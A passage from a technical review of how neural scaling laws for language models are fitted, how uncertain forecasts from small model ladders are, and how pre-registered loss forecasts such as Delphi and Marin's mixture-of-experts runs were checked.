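The technique is called variable projection. A grid of 1,024 starting points over all five constants would allow only four values of each. The reduced problem is also much better conditioned. In the same example, the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions fell from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to about 11.

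Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 artificial datasets with noise, an asymmetric scaling law and drifting groups. The table gives the largest error in the exponent a.

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716 percent |
| Direct fit from one random starting point | 296 percent |
| Direct fit with logarithms and a grid of starting points | 44 percent |
| Variable projection | 34 percent |

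These conditions were deliberately hard, and most of the datasets had more noise than Czech and colleagues found in real IsoFLOP experiments. In typical cases, variable projection was about as accurate as a careful direct fit. Its advantages are that it takes little code and rarely fails badly.

The method minimizes squared errors, so it lacks the Huber loss's protection against bad runs. Czech and colleagues removed outliers before most of their fits to real data. The choice of error measure can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. On the 217 recovered Hoffmann runs below 10²¹ operations, squared errors gave β = 0.46 and E = 1.91, while a Huber fit gave β = 0.41 and E = 1.83. A better search also can't separate A from B if every run in the ladder has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, because the runs don't contain the necessary information.

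### Fitting a ladder in size alone

If every model in the ladder follows the same rule for how much data it trains on, the scaling law needs only the three constants in L(N) = E + A/N^α. The researcher can fit them in a spreadsheet by trying values of α between 0 and 1 in small steps, regressing the loss on N^(−α) at each step, and keeping the α with the smallest total error. The intercept of that regression is E and its slope is A.

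If three of the sizes are evenly spaced, each r times the one before, a hand calculation gives a useful check. With losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ from smallest to largest,

r^α = (L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃) and E = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)/(r^α − 1).

For example, the 2022 constants with unlimited data give losses of 2.464, 2.044 and 1.852 at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. The drops are 0.420 and 0.192. Their ratio is 10^α = 2.19, so α = 0.34 and E = 1.69. If the second drop is at least as large as the first, the three points give no evidence of a floor, and no positive α fits them.

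Many researchers instead fit a straight line to the logarithms of size and loss, which leaves out the floor. Li and colleagues found the practice very common and advise against it, partly because taking logarithms exaggerates errors at small values.

### What a report must disclose

*(Mis)Fitting* is mainly a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, and it shows how rarely a reader could repeat the fit.

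| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

To find out how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted three collections of runs (the recovered Hoffmann data, those of Porian and colleagues, and their own), changing one decision at a time. Nearly every decision moved the recommended split, though not in a consistent direction. The choice of runs had an especially clear effect. At large scale, the fitted law gave an optimum of fewer than 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and more than 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. Adding checkpoints from the middle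 of training only sometimes made the fits more stable.

Their checklist for authors covers the whole process from training to fitting. For the fit itself, a reader needs to know:

- the formula, and any assumption built into it, such as α = β;
- the number of runs, with the size and token count of each, and whether any data repeated;
- how the researchers counted parameters and compute, including whether they counted embeddings;
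- how they chose the hyperparameters and model shapes, and how these change with size;
- which loss or score they used, on which text and at which checkpoints, and whether they smoothed or interpolated it;
- which runs they left out;
- the error measure, the algorithm and its settings, and the starting points;
- how they checked the result, for example with larger held-out runs or with confidence intervals.

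The errors in the 2022 fit suggest reporting a few more details. Authors should give the constants to at least four significant figures, because N and D are so large that rounding an exponent in the third decimal place visibly changes the predicted loss. They should also state whether they summed or averaged the errors, and whether each bootstrap refit ran to convergence from its own starting points. The most useful addition is a table with N, D and the final loss of every run. A reader could have used one to find the mistakes in the 2022 fit within an afternoon, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues first had to work out the losses from the colors of the dots.

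## What a handful of sizes can and cannot establish

The curve L(N) = E + A/N^α has three constants, so fitting it to a ladder of four sizes leaves one degree of freedom (four measurements minus three constants). Very different curves can therefore match every model on the ladder and still give different predictions for the target.

### Two curves that agree on the ladder

Take a ladder of 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters and compare two curves:

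L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 and L = 1.50 + 98.4/N^0.2514.

The first has the 2022 constants, with unlimited data.

| Parameters | First curve | Second curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.464 | 2.459 | 0.005 |
| 200 million | 2.302 | 2.306 | −0.004 |
| 400 million | 2.173 | 2.177 | −0.003 |
| 800 million | 2.072 | 2.069 | 0.003 |
| 100 billion | 1.764 | 1.669 | 0.095 |

On the ladder, the two curves differ in loss by at most about 0.005, but at 100 billion parameters they differ by almost 0.1. The second curve predicts that a model of 17 billion parameters would reach the loss that the first predicts for 100 billion. The second curve has a smaller exponent and a lower floor, so its loss declines more slowly toward a lower limit. Over an eightfold range of sizes, that looks much like a faster decline toward a higher floor.

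Researchers often report R² as evidence of a good fit:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared deviations from the average loss).

If the four measured losses lie exactly on the first curve, the second curve has an R² of 0.9992. Even a straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no floor, reaches 0.994. That line forecasts a loss of 1.38 at 100 billion parameters. R² is high in both cases because the loss falls by 0.39 along the ladder, and almost any smooth declining curve reproduces most of that fall. The forecast depends on how the curve bends, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in loss.

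### How noise widens the forecast

Telling the two curves apart requires measuring losses to within a few thousandths, but changing the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, can move the loss by more than that. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the effect at about 0.02. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.008 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens. Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, produced nearly as much variation. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.0027 over five runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens.

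The next table applies these three noise levels to the four-size ladder. It assumes that the measured losses happen to fall exactly on the first curve, and it keeps every curve that they can't rule out at the usual 95 percent level. (A curve survives if its squared misses add up to less than 3.84 times the squared noise and its floor isn't negative.)

| Noise in each loss | Surviving forecasts at 100 billion parameters |
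|---|---|
| 0.0027 | 1.70 to 1.82 |
| 0.008 | 1.53 to 1.90 |
| 0.02 | 1.30 to 2.01 |

The 800-million-parameter model already has a loss of 2.07, so at the highest noise level we can conclude little from the ladder except that the larger model will have a lower loss.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, put the variation between initializations much higher, at up to 4 percent of the loss, or 0.08 at a loss of 2. This figure describes the worst cases in the literature, while the standard deviations above describe ordinary scatter among runs that went well. A ladder can have very little ordinary scatter and still contain one bad run. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a 111-million-parameter model five times at each of many settings, and the final loss hardly varied except with a constant learning rate at the highest value tested, where sudden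 spikes in the loss left some runs much worse than others.

Choshen and colleagues collected losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them, each time predicting the loss of the largest model in a family from smaller ones. The best forecasts typically missed by about 4 percent. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent, so the laws were useful. But an error of 4 percent is larger than the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and too large to settle most choices between similar training recipes.

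A single anomalous model could make a forecast inaccurate, and cross-validation, which refits the curve with some models left out, did not reliably identify that model. Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and recommend more if the budget allows. They prefer adding sizes to repeating runs of the same size, since each new size comes with a new seed. But five models don't guarantee a reliable fit. In McLeish and colleagues' comparison, refitting with only five noticeably changed the exponent.

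Noise makes forecasts unreliable mainly by causing errors in the estimated irreducible loss, or floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a forecast becomes less certain with distance from the ladder even when the floor is known. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, because an error in it also changes the fitted exponent and coefficient. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples, the laws diverged at larger sizes mainly because their estimated floors differed. The researchers warn that comparing two laws far enough beyond the ladder amounts to comparing two estimates of the floor, which are unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

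Lourie and colleagues' comparison of normalization layers shows how the assumption about the floor can reverse a decision. They fitted one law to transformers that normalize before each sublayer (pre-norm) and another to those that normalize after it (post-norm). Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one. Both versions predicted the held-out models about equally well, so that check gave no basis for choosing between them. The researchers chose pre-norm because it was better within the range they had measured and easier to tune.

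### Equally good fits to published ladders

More runs don't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published collections of 81 to 149 runs each: Krajewski and colleagues' models, Delphi, and the recovered runs of Hoffmann and colleagues and of Llama 3. They fitted the joint loss law in the standard way and recorded the total error. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible forecast at 300 times the compute of the largest run, with 20 tokens per parameter.

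Depending on the collection, the two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The relative differences in loss are much smaller, because loss changes slowly with compute at that scale. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 14 would lower the loss by about 0.06, and multiplying it by 146 would lower it by about 0.09. A developer might accept that uncertainty when predicting the loss, but couldn't when budgeting compute for a target loss.

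Two features of the search affect these factors in opposite directions. The standard fits had not reached the lowest possible error, so a better fit would exclude some of the alternative curves that qualified. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search to find the extreme curves, so they may have missed even more extreme ones.

They also built an artificial example to show that the problem can remain even when the fit is nearly perfect. They generated ten losses with 2 percent noise from two power laws, joined so that several curves would fit well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, two fits with errors less than 0.12 percent apart differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

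### Searching every possible curve

An ordinary fitting program reports one curve and says nothing about the others. Mlodozeniec and Frei's alternative, called branch and bound, examines whole ranges of constants at once. For a ladder in size alone, they rewrite the law as

L = E + P × r^s,

where P is the size penalty of the smallest model, r = e^(−α), and s is the natural logarithm of N divided by the smallest size. Raising E, P or r never lowers the predicted loss of any model on the ladder. If each constant lies within a known range (together these ranges form a "box"), the three lowest values give the lowest possible prediction for every model, and the three highest values give the highest.

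For example, consider the box with E between 1.4 and 1.5 and P between 0.7 and 0.8. At the smallest size s is zero, so every curve in the box predicts a loss between 2.1 and 2.3 there, whatever its exponent. If the measured loss is 2.464, every one of these curves misses by at least 0.164. Adding up such unavoidable errors over all the models gives a lower bound on the total error of any curve in the box. The search then works as follows:

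1. Start with one box that covers all plausible constants, and test a curve from it.
2. Split the box with the smallest lower bound in half, then calculate a lower bound and test a curve for each half.
3. Discard any box whose lower bound is no better than the total error of the best curve found so far.
4. Repeat until the best curve's error is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining lower bound.

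At that point, no curve in the original box can have a total error more than the tolerance below that of the best curve found. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves whose total error is close to the minimum. In the artificial example, the curves within 1 percent of the minimum gave forecasts from 0.120 to 0.239, a twofold range.

The guarantee holds only for the chosen formula, measure of error and range of constants. It also takes the measured losses as given, though a new seed would change them and move the whole band. The band has no stated probability of containing the target's loss, which can fall outside it if the formula is wrong or the measurements are noisy. The calculation is practical for three constants. Each end of the band in the artificial example took less than a minute to compute. For the five constants of the joint loss law, Mlodozeniec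 and Frei could certify the best fit but could not certify the band to a tight enough tolerance, so they used a local search on the four published collections.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

Many papers give a confidence interval instead of a band. The most common method, the bootstrap, works poorly on a short ladder. When a researcher draws four runs with replacement from four sizes, about a third of the samples contain only one or two different sizes, too few to determine three constants. More than half contain exactly three, and the curve then usually passes through all of them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) faces a simpler version of this problem when fitting a straight line through three points, and calls the resulting estimate "essentially degenerate".

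Estimating the noise from the fit's residuals is no safer. With four sizes and three constants, the curve follows the noise so closely that the typical residual is only half as large as the noise. The standard correction for this widens the interval. With many spare measurements, a 95 percent interval extends about 2 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With four sizes, which leave one degree of freedom, it extends 12.7 standard errors. With five sizes it extends 4.3, and with six, 3.2. Adding a fifth size therefore narrows the interval much more than adding a ninth would. Measuring the noise separately, with several seeds at one size, also helps, because the width of the interval then no longer depends on the fit's few residuals.

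*M3* (2026), which describes a transformer trained on financial market data instead of text, shows how wide an interval can be even with more runs. Its ladder has five sizes, each trained on four amounts of data, which gives 20 losses. The 95 percent interval for the size exponent runs from 0.26 to 0.51, so doubling the parameter count could cut the size penalty by anywhere from 16 to 30 percent. Each configuration had only one run, so according to the paper, the interval doesn't capture variation between seeds.

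Standard intervals also assume that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a normal distribution. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, tested these intervals beyond the fitted range on simulated data resembling the Pythia models. Nominal 95 percent intervals had a joint coverage of only 61 percent. Joint coverage normally requires every held-out loss to fall inside its interval, so this figure doesn't mean that a single forecast fails 39 percent of the time. Ten independent intervals that were each correct 95 percent of the time would all be correct only about 60 percent of the time.

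Their alternative, conformal prediction, sets some runs aside, measures the fitted curve's relative error on each, and uses a high percentile of those errors as the margin around a forecast. In the simulation, intervals designed for 90 percent coverage achieved 89.7 percent. The method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, but its standard guarantee requires the new case to resemble the runs set aside, and a much larger model may not. A 90 percent interval also requires setting aside at least nine runs, more than most ladders have in total.

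### When the formula is uncertain too

An interval or band calculated under one formula leaves out the possibility that another formula is right. One alternative is the broken power law, whose exponent changes partway along the curve. With a single break it can take the form

L = a + b × N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N^(c₁)/d)^(1/f))^(−f).

Here a is the floor. If f is positive, the exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁ around the size at which N^(c₁) equals d, and f determines how gradual the change is. The formula has six constants, and each further change of exponent adds three.

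*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to several variables at once, including size, training tokens, unique data and learning rate. Its formula gave the best extrapolations on eight of nine language tasks. On held-out runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the formula's typical error in predicting loss was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the joint loss law.

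Even this flexible formula can't reveal a break far beyond the fitted points. Caballero and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a small network must discover which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The network's loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps and then falls. In a simulation without noise, the formula predicted the curve beyond a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break. Repeating runs to reduce noise therefore can't reveal a change that begins far above the largest model in the ladder.

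Other critics object to the joint loss law's separate terms for size and data, which make the gain from more data the same at every model size. The team behind the Step Law trained about 1,000 models and found that this gain depended on size. In their formula, called Farseer, both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with N:

L = e^(a₃N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−q), where q = e^(a₁N^α + b₁).

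Li and colleagues tested it on runs outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the joint loss law. Accuracy depended heavily on the sizes in the ladder. When they fitted models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the forecast for a 6.4-billion-parameter model was off by 0.6 percent. Including models of up to 5.4 billion reduced the error to 0.06 percent, partly because 5.4 billion is so close to 6.4 billion.

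Bryant and Liu argue that the joint loss law fails in three ways when data are scarce or repeated. As the amount of data approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, although a model that has learned nothing can simply give every token the same probability. The law also implies that a larger model is always better, so it can't represent overfitting. And it has only one variable for data, so it can't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. They propose

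L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, and U is the number of unique tokens. The loss approaches L₀ when h is very large, and the formula reduces to the joint loss law when h is small and data are plentiful.

They compared several formulas on published collections of runs, withholding roughly the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The table gives the typical percentage error on the withheld runs for three of the collections. The last collection comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues that trained models on repeated data.

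| Formula | Constants | Hoffmann data | Farseer data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss law | 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 9 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The broken power law did badly here partly because Bryant and Liu used a version that merges size, data and compute into a single variable. Caballero and colleagues' newer formula does not merge them. Each of the three teams found its own formula best overall, so an independent comparison would be more useful than any of these results. Bryant and Liu's formula did worse than the joint loss law in one of their own experiments, on transformers trained on simple children's stories.

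With four or five sizes, a researcher can't fit any of these alternatives, since each has at least six constants. Such a short ladder also can't show that the simple curve is wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends looking for trends in the misses, because a trend would suggest that the slope or floor is changing. But when a least-squares fit with three constants has only four sizes, the misses always alternate in sign, whatever the true curve looks like. A trend can become visible only with several more sizes.

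### What narrows the range

The remedies differ greatly in how much compute they need. The next table shows the effect of applying three of them to the original four-size ladder with a noise of 0.008. It assumes, as before, that the losses fall on the first curve, and the compute column also assumes that the data grow in proportion to model size.

| Change to the ladder | Surviving forecasts at 100 billion | Relative compute |
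|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 to 1.90 | 1 |
| Nine runs at every size | 1.70 to 1.82 | 9 |
| Sizes of 8, 37, 172 and 800 million | 1.71 to 1.81 | 0.8 |
| Irreducible loss known to be 1.69 | 1.75 to 1.77 | 1 |

Averaging nine runs divides the noise by three but takes nine times as much compute. Adding smaller models to the ladder reduces the uncertainty in the fit by about as much, because the wider range makes the bend in the curve easier to see, and the added models take less compute than the original ladder. This only works if the small models follow the same curve as the large ones and are equally well tuned. Tuning can take hundreds of configurations per size. Repeated runs don't correct poor tuning, because every seed has the same excess loss. They are most useful for measuring the noise and exposing a bad run. Several seeds at one small size give a first estimate of the noise for little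 compute, and a second run at the largest size checks the measurement that most influences the forecast.

A researcher can report the full range of good fits without training more models. If the fit tries many values of α, the researcher can keep every value for which the sum of squared errors exceeds the minimum by less than 3.84 times the noise variance, and report the highest and lowest forecasts from those values. Readers can then see whether the ladder supports the decision based on it.

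Knowing the irreducible loss, E, would help most, but nobody can measure it directly, and a wrong value gives false confidence. On the four-size ladder, an error of 0.05 in the assumed E moves the forecast by about 0.03, three times the margin in the last row of the table. A value from another project is a poor substitute because E depends on the text and the tokenizer. Sharing one value between two architectures trained on the same data, as Lourie and colleagues did, is easier to defend. If E is the entropy of the text, it should be the same for both, and sharing it means the comparison no longer depends on two separate noisy estimates.

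Theory might eventually supply an exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the exponent for data as γ/(2β), where γ and β describe statistical properties of the language. This β is unrelated to the exponent in the joint loss law. Because γ and β have to be estimated from measurements, the prediction has its own uncertainty. It also doesn't give the exponent for model size.

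A researcher can also borrow constants from another model family. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues and estimated only the remaining constants from each new family. For OLMo, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1 percent. For OPT, a family of models from Meta, the forecast for the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37 percent when based on an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15 percent when based on a 30-billion-parameter model.

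Choshen and colleagues saw some reason for optimism in the fitted constants, because A rose with α across families in a nearly fixed relationship. Some of that pattern would appear even if the families had little in common. If several families have a similar size penalty at some typical size N₀, then log A must be close to a constant plus α × log N₀. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a new family will have the same exponent, and checking a borrowed curve requires at least one larger model from the new family.

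## Predicting a larger model and checking the prediction

A scaling law can fit every model on its ladder and still be wrong about the target, so it needs to be tested on a model left out of the fit. A researcher who already knows that model's loss can easily spoil the test, often unintentionally, by dropping a run, changing the formula or switching to another held-out text until the prediction matches.

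### Setting up a fair test

A researcher can test a scaling law without training any new models by fitting it to the smaller models they already have, forecasting the results of the largest ones and comparing the forecasts with the measured results. Leaving out runs at random instead only tests how well the curve predicts results between known points.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web tool built on the Delphi ladder, applies this design to midtraining, a late phase of training on a more specialized mixture of data. For each mixture and learning rate, the tool fits

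L(C) = E + A × (C/10¹⁸)^(−α)

to the loss on mathematical text, using base models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. It then compares the curve with models of 10²¹ and 10²² operations, which the fit never uses. A slider removes the largest runs from the fit. With a cutoff of 2 × 10²⁰ the forecasts get worse, and with much lower cutoffs the fit collapses. Anyone with a ladder can repeat this exercise in a few minutes, and it shows how much the forecast owes to the top one or two runs.

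Holding out runs from the ladder usually tests a shorter extrapolation than the one the researcher cares about. If the largest run used 100 times the compute of the smallest, no choice of held-out runs can test a 300-fold extrapolation. Only the target model can, so the researcher has to commit to a forecast before training it. Publishing the forecast in advance, with a date others can verify, is called pre-registration. A useful pre-registration specifies the data, the tokenizer, the rules for hyperparameters, and the text and checkpoint used to measure the final loss. It also specifies the formula, the runs in the fit and the error measure, and gives an interval so that the forecast can be proved wrong. If the developers expect to change the recipe during the run, they should say beforehand how they will score the result.

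Without such a commitment, readers can't tell how many attempts a successful forecast took. Suppose a forecast has a one-in-ten chance of landing within the tolerance by luck. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Ten variants of the same fit are not independent, so the chance is lower, but nobody outside the project knows by how much.

The forecast also needs a simple baseline, because loss changes slowly and a small percentage error can sound more impressive than it is. One baseline repeats the loss of the largest small run. Another extends a straight line on logarithmic axes through the two ends of the ladder. If the target took 10²³ operations, the ladder covered a hundredfold range of compute ending at 1/300 of the target's, and losses followed Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, then repeating the last loss would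 give a forecast 19 percent too high and the straight line would give one 15 percent too low. A scaling law that missed by 1 percent would clearly be more accurate than either baseline. If the target were only twice as large as the largest small run, a 1 percent error would be much weaker evidence that the law is useful.

### Converting a loss error into compute

A percentage error in loss is hard to interpret by itself. It helps to ask how much more or less compute would have produced the same difference. Suppose that loss falls with compute as

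L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ),

where K is a constant and γ is the exponent of loss in compute. The slope of this curve is −γ(L − E)/C, so a small loss error δ corresponds to a relative compute error of about

δ/(γ(L − E)).

If compute is split optimally between model size and data, the joint loss law gives γ = αβ/(α + β), which is 0.178 with the refitted constants.

For a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 628 billion tokens, the refitted law gives a size penalty of 0.116 and a data penalty of 0.100, so L − E is 0.216 and the loss is 2.033. The denominator is 0.178 × 0.216 = 0.0386. An error of 0.2 percent in the loss is 0.0041 nats, and 0.0041/0.0386 is about 0.11, so the error is equivalent to using about 11 percent more or less compute.

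The approximation is inaccurate for larger errors, and the exact factor is (1 + δ/(L − E))^(1/γ). The table gives this factor for a model whose loss is higher than forecast. The last column converts the factor into time, assuming developers' training compute grows fourfold each year.

| Loss above the forecast | In nats | Factor in compute | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 0.004 | 1.11 | 1 month |
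| 1 percent | 0.020 | 1.65 | 4 months |
| 4 percent | 0.081 | 6.0 | 15 months |

Choshen and colleagues found that the best forecasts across published model families are typically off by 4 percent. An error of that size corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute.

The conversion from loss error to compute depends on E, which is poorly known. With the 2022 values of E and γ and the same loss of 2.033, an error of 0.2 percent would correspond to 8 percent of compute instead of 11. The conversion also depends on scale. A run with 100 times as much compute would be closer to the loss floor, so the same 0.2 percent would correspond to about 23 percent of compute. If the percentage error in forecast loss stays constant as runs get larger, the equivalent error in compute therefore grows.

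### Forecasts before 2025

OpenAI forecast the final loss of GPT-4 by fitting a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), the team made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell very close to the curve. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training compute, so outsiders can't check the fit.

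The same report describes a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate in each. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

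In 2024, Gadre and colleagues published a test that others could inspect, in which they trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They forecast the loss of an overtrained model. They also predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over a set of benchmarks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average.

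Meta used a ladder of models trained with up to 10²² operations to plan its largest Llama 3 model (2024), which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many. Meta forecast the model's ARC-Challenge benchmark score with a two-step method like the OLMo ladder's, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But the small models didn't score high enough to fit the sigmoid, so Meta had to add its older Llama 2 models, which were trained on different data with a different tokenizer.

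### Delphi

The best-documented forecast so far comes from the Delphi suite, which Will Held and the community of Marin, an open research project, published in May 2026. They trained groups of models, using equal compute within each group and from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations across groups, and fitted a scaling law to the results. They then used the law to pre-register a prediction of the final loss for a run with about 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run. They also trained held-out models at 10²¹ and 10²² operations, which test the law on smaller extrapolations.

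According to Marin, the target model has 24.96 billion parameters, including embeddings, and 628 billion training tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the model's final loss. An error of that size corresponds to roughly a tenth of the run's compute by the calculation above, which gives only the order of magnitude because its constants come from other text. The error is also about the size of the differences between random seeds in the studies that measured them, so a better law could hardly have shown a smaller one.

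The 0.2 percent applies only to the loss forecast. Marin forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K separately, again in two steps. The models in the fit were all so small that their accuracy stayed near chance, so Marin fitted the sigmoid to an external pool of models. The score forecasts therefore assume that models trained with other recipes turn the same probabilities into the same accuracy, an assumption the loss forecast doesn't need.

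This success is compatible with Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that nearly equal fits to published ladders, including Delphi, could differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in compute. Near the scale of the 25-billion-parameter run, those factors amount to only about 4 and 6 percent of the loss. They also describe the most extreme curves that a deliberate search found, whereas Marin used one curve from an ordinary fit, and nothing pushes such a fit toward either extreme.

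Luck may also have helped. If a forecast were equally likely to land anywhere in a band 4 percent wide that contained the true loss, it would come within 0.2 percent of that loss about one time in ten. The result is good evidence for Marin's way of training and fitting, but no one could have known beforehand from the fit alone that the error would be so small. A team needs a record of several forecasts to judge that in advance.

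### Marin's mixture-of-experts forecasts

Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, forecasts a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion total parameters and 16 billion active. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²³ operations. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run landed within 1 percent of the forecast, so its loss was between about 2.23 and 2.27. This is a looser match than Delphi's. If the reducible loss and the exponent resemble those in the worked case, an error of a full 1 percent would correspond to a factor of about 1.65 in compute.

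Another model, Snowball, has 67 billion total parameters but only 2 billion active ones. It was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 5,000 per active parameter, which is far from compute-optimal. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that this run also came within 1 percent of its target loss. Neither run had the sudden jumps in loss that can ruin a forecast no matter how good the curve is.

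In August 2026 Marin started a run more than 20 times as large, for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the ladder had four models between 1.6 and 27.7 billion parameters and used about 1 percent of the final compute. The small runs also revealed abnormal gradients, which led the team to add a penalty that stops the model's output scores from growing too large.

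The team published its forecast, but the run is a poor test of it. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the developers would keep improving the model during training, so the forecast should be treated as a lower bound on performance. They changed the data mixture, the way the hardware divides work among experts, and the length of text the model reads at once. The run finished on November 5. A final loss below the forecast could reflect these improvements, a forecast that was too high, or both, and a single run can't show which. Dial says the team wanted the best possible model by December, and that predictable training was one goal among several. Most developers will face the same conflict, since they won't want to withhold a known improvement from an expensive run to keep an experiment clean.

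### Ranking recipes instead of forecasting a loss

Often a developer only needs to know which of two recipes will be better at the target's size, not what the target's loss will be. To test such predictions, Magnusson and colleagues trained models for *DataDecide* (2025) on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 tokens per parameter. They used the smaller models to predict which collection in each pair would give better benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters.

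Ranking the collections by their results at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, identified the better one in about 80 percent of pairs. None of the eight scaling-law methods tested was more accurate for the same compute.

The noise in an extrapolation helps explain why. Suppose one recipe beats another by 2σ at every size, where σ is the random error of a single measurement. The difference between two measurements has an error of √2 × σ, so a single comparison at a small size is wrong 8 percent of the time. If the researcher instead fits a straight line for each recipe to four sizes that span a factor of 100, and extrapolates both to a target 1,000 times as large as the smallest model, each forecast has an error of 1.4σ and the comparison is wrong 16 percent of the time. If each of the four sizes is only double the previous one, each forecast has an error of 3.8σ and the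 comparison is wrong 36 percent of the time. Extrapolating is better than comparing once at a small size only if the gap between recipes changes with size by more than this added noise.

The ranking of recipes had little chance to change in *DataDecide*, because going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters increases size less than sevenfold and compute about 44-fold. Such a test would miss a recipe that overtakes another only at a thousand times the compute. A developer can still use the ranking at the largest size they can train as the baseline that any scaling law has to beat.

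### Forecasting from the start of a run

Once the target run begins, its early losses become available. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what language models can do with these losses.

They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20 percent of a run together with its settings, description and code, and asked for a forecast of the rest of the curve. They scored the forecasts by skill, which is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

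On smooth loss curves, the best language model reached a skill of 0.66, against 0.62 for the best curve-fitting program, which was given only the numbers. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the language model scored 0.43 and the program 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail. The language models did best when a description included information that the curve didn't. In one experiment, pairs of runs differed in a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the curve. Two language models ordered all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, while picking the run that was ahead was right 46 percent of the time.

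In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) gave records of past runs to TabPFN, a network trained to make predictions from tables of numbers. On one collection of Marin runs, its average error in final loss was 0.008 for model sizes in those records, compared with 0.029 for a fitted joint loss law. For larger models, the errors were 0.018 for TabPFN and 0.021 for the law, so TabPFN lost most of its advantage when it had to extrapolate.

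Li and Liu also froze a TabPFN forecast for the 535-billion-parameter run after observing its first 4 percent. Over the next 14 checkpoints, up to about 15 percent of training, the forecast's average error was 0.022, against 0.058 for Marin's published law. The comparison favors Li and Liu because Marin's law used only the four ladder models. With only those four, TabPFN's error was 0.079, so the early losses improved its forecast. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived.

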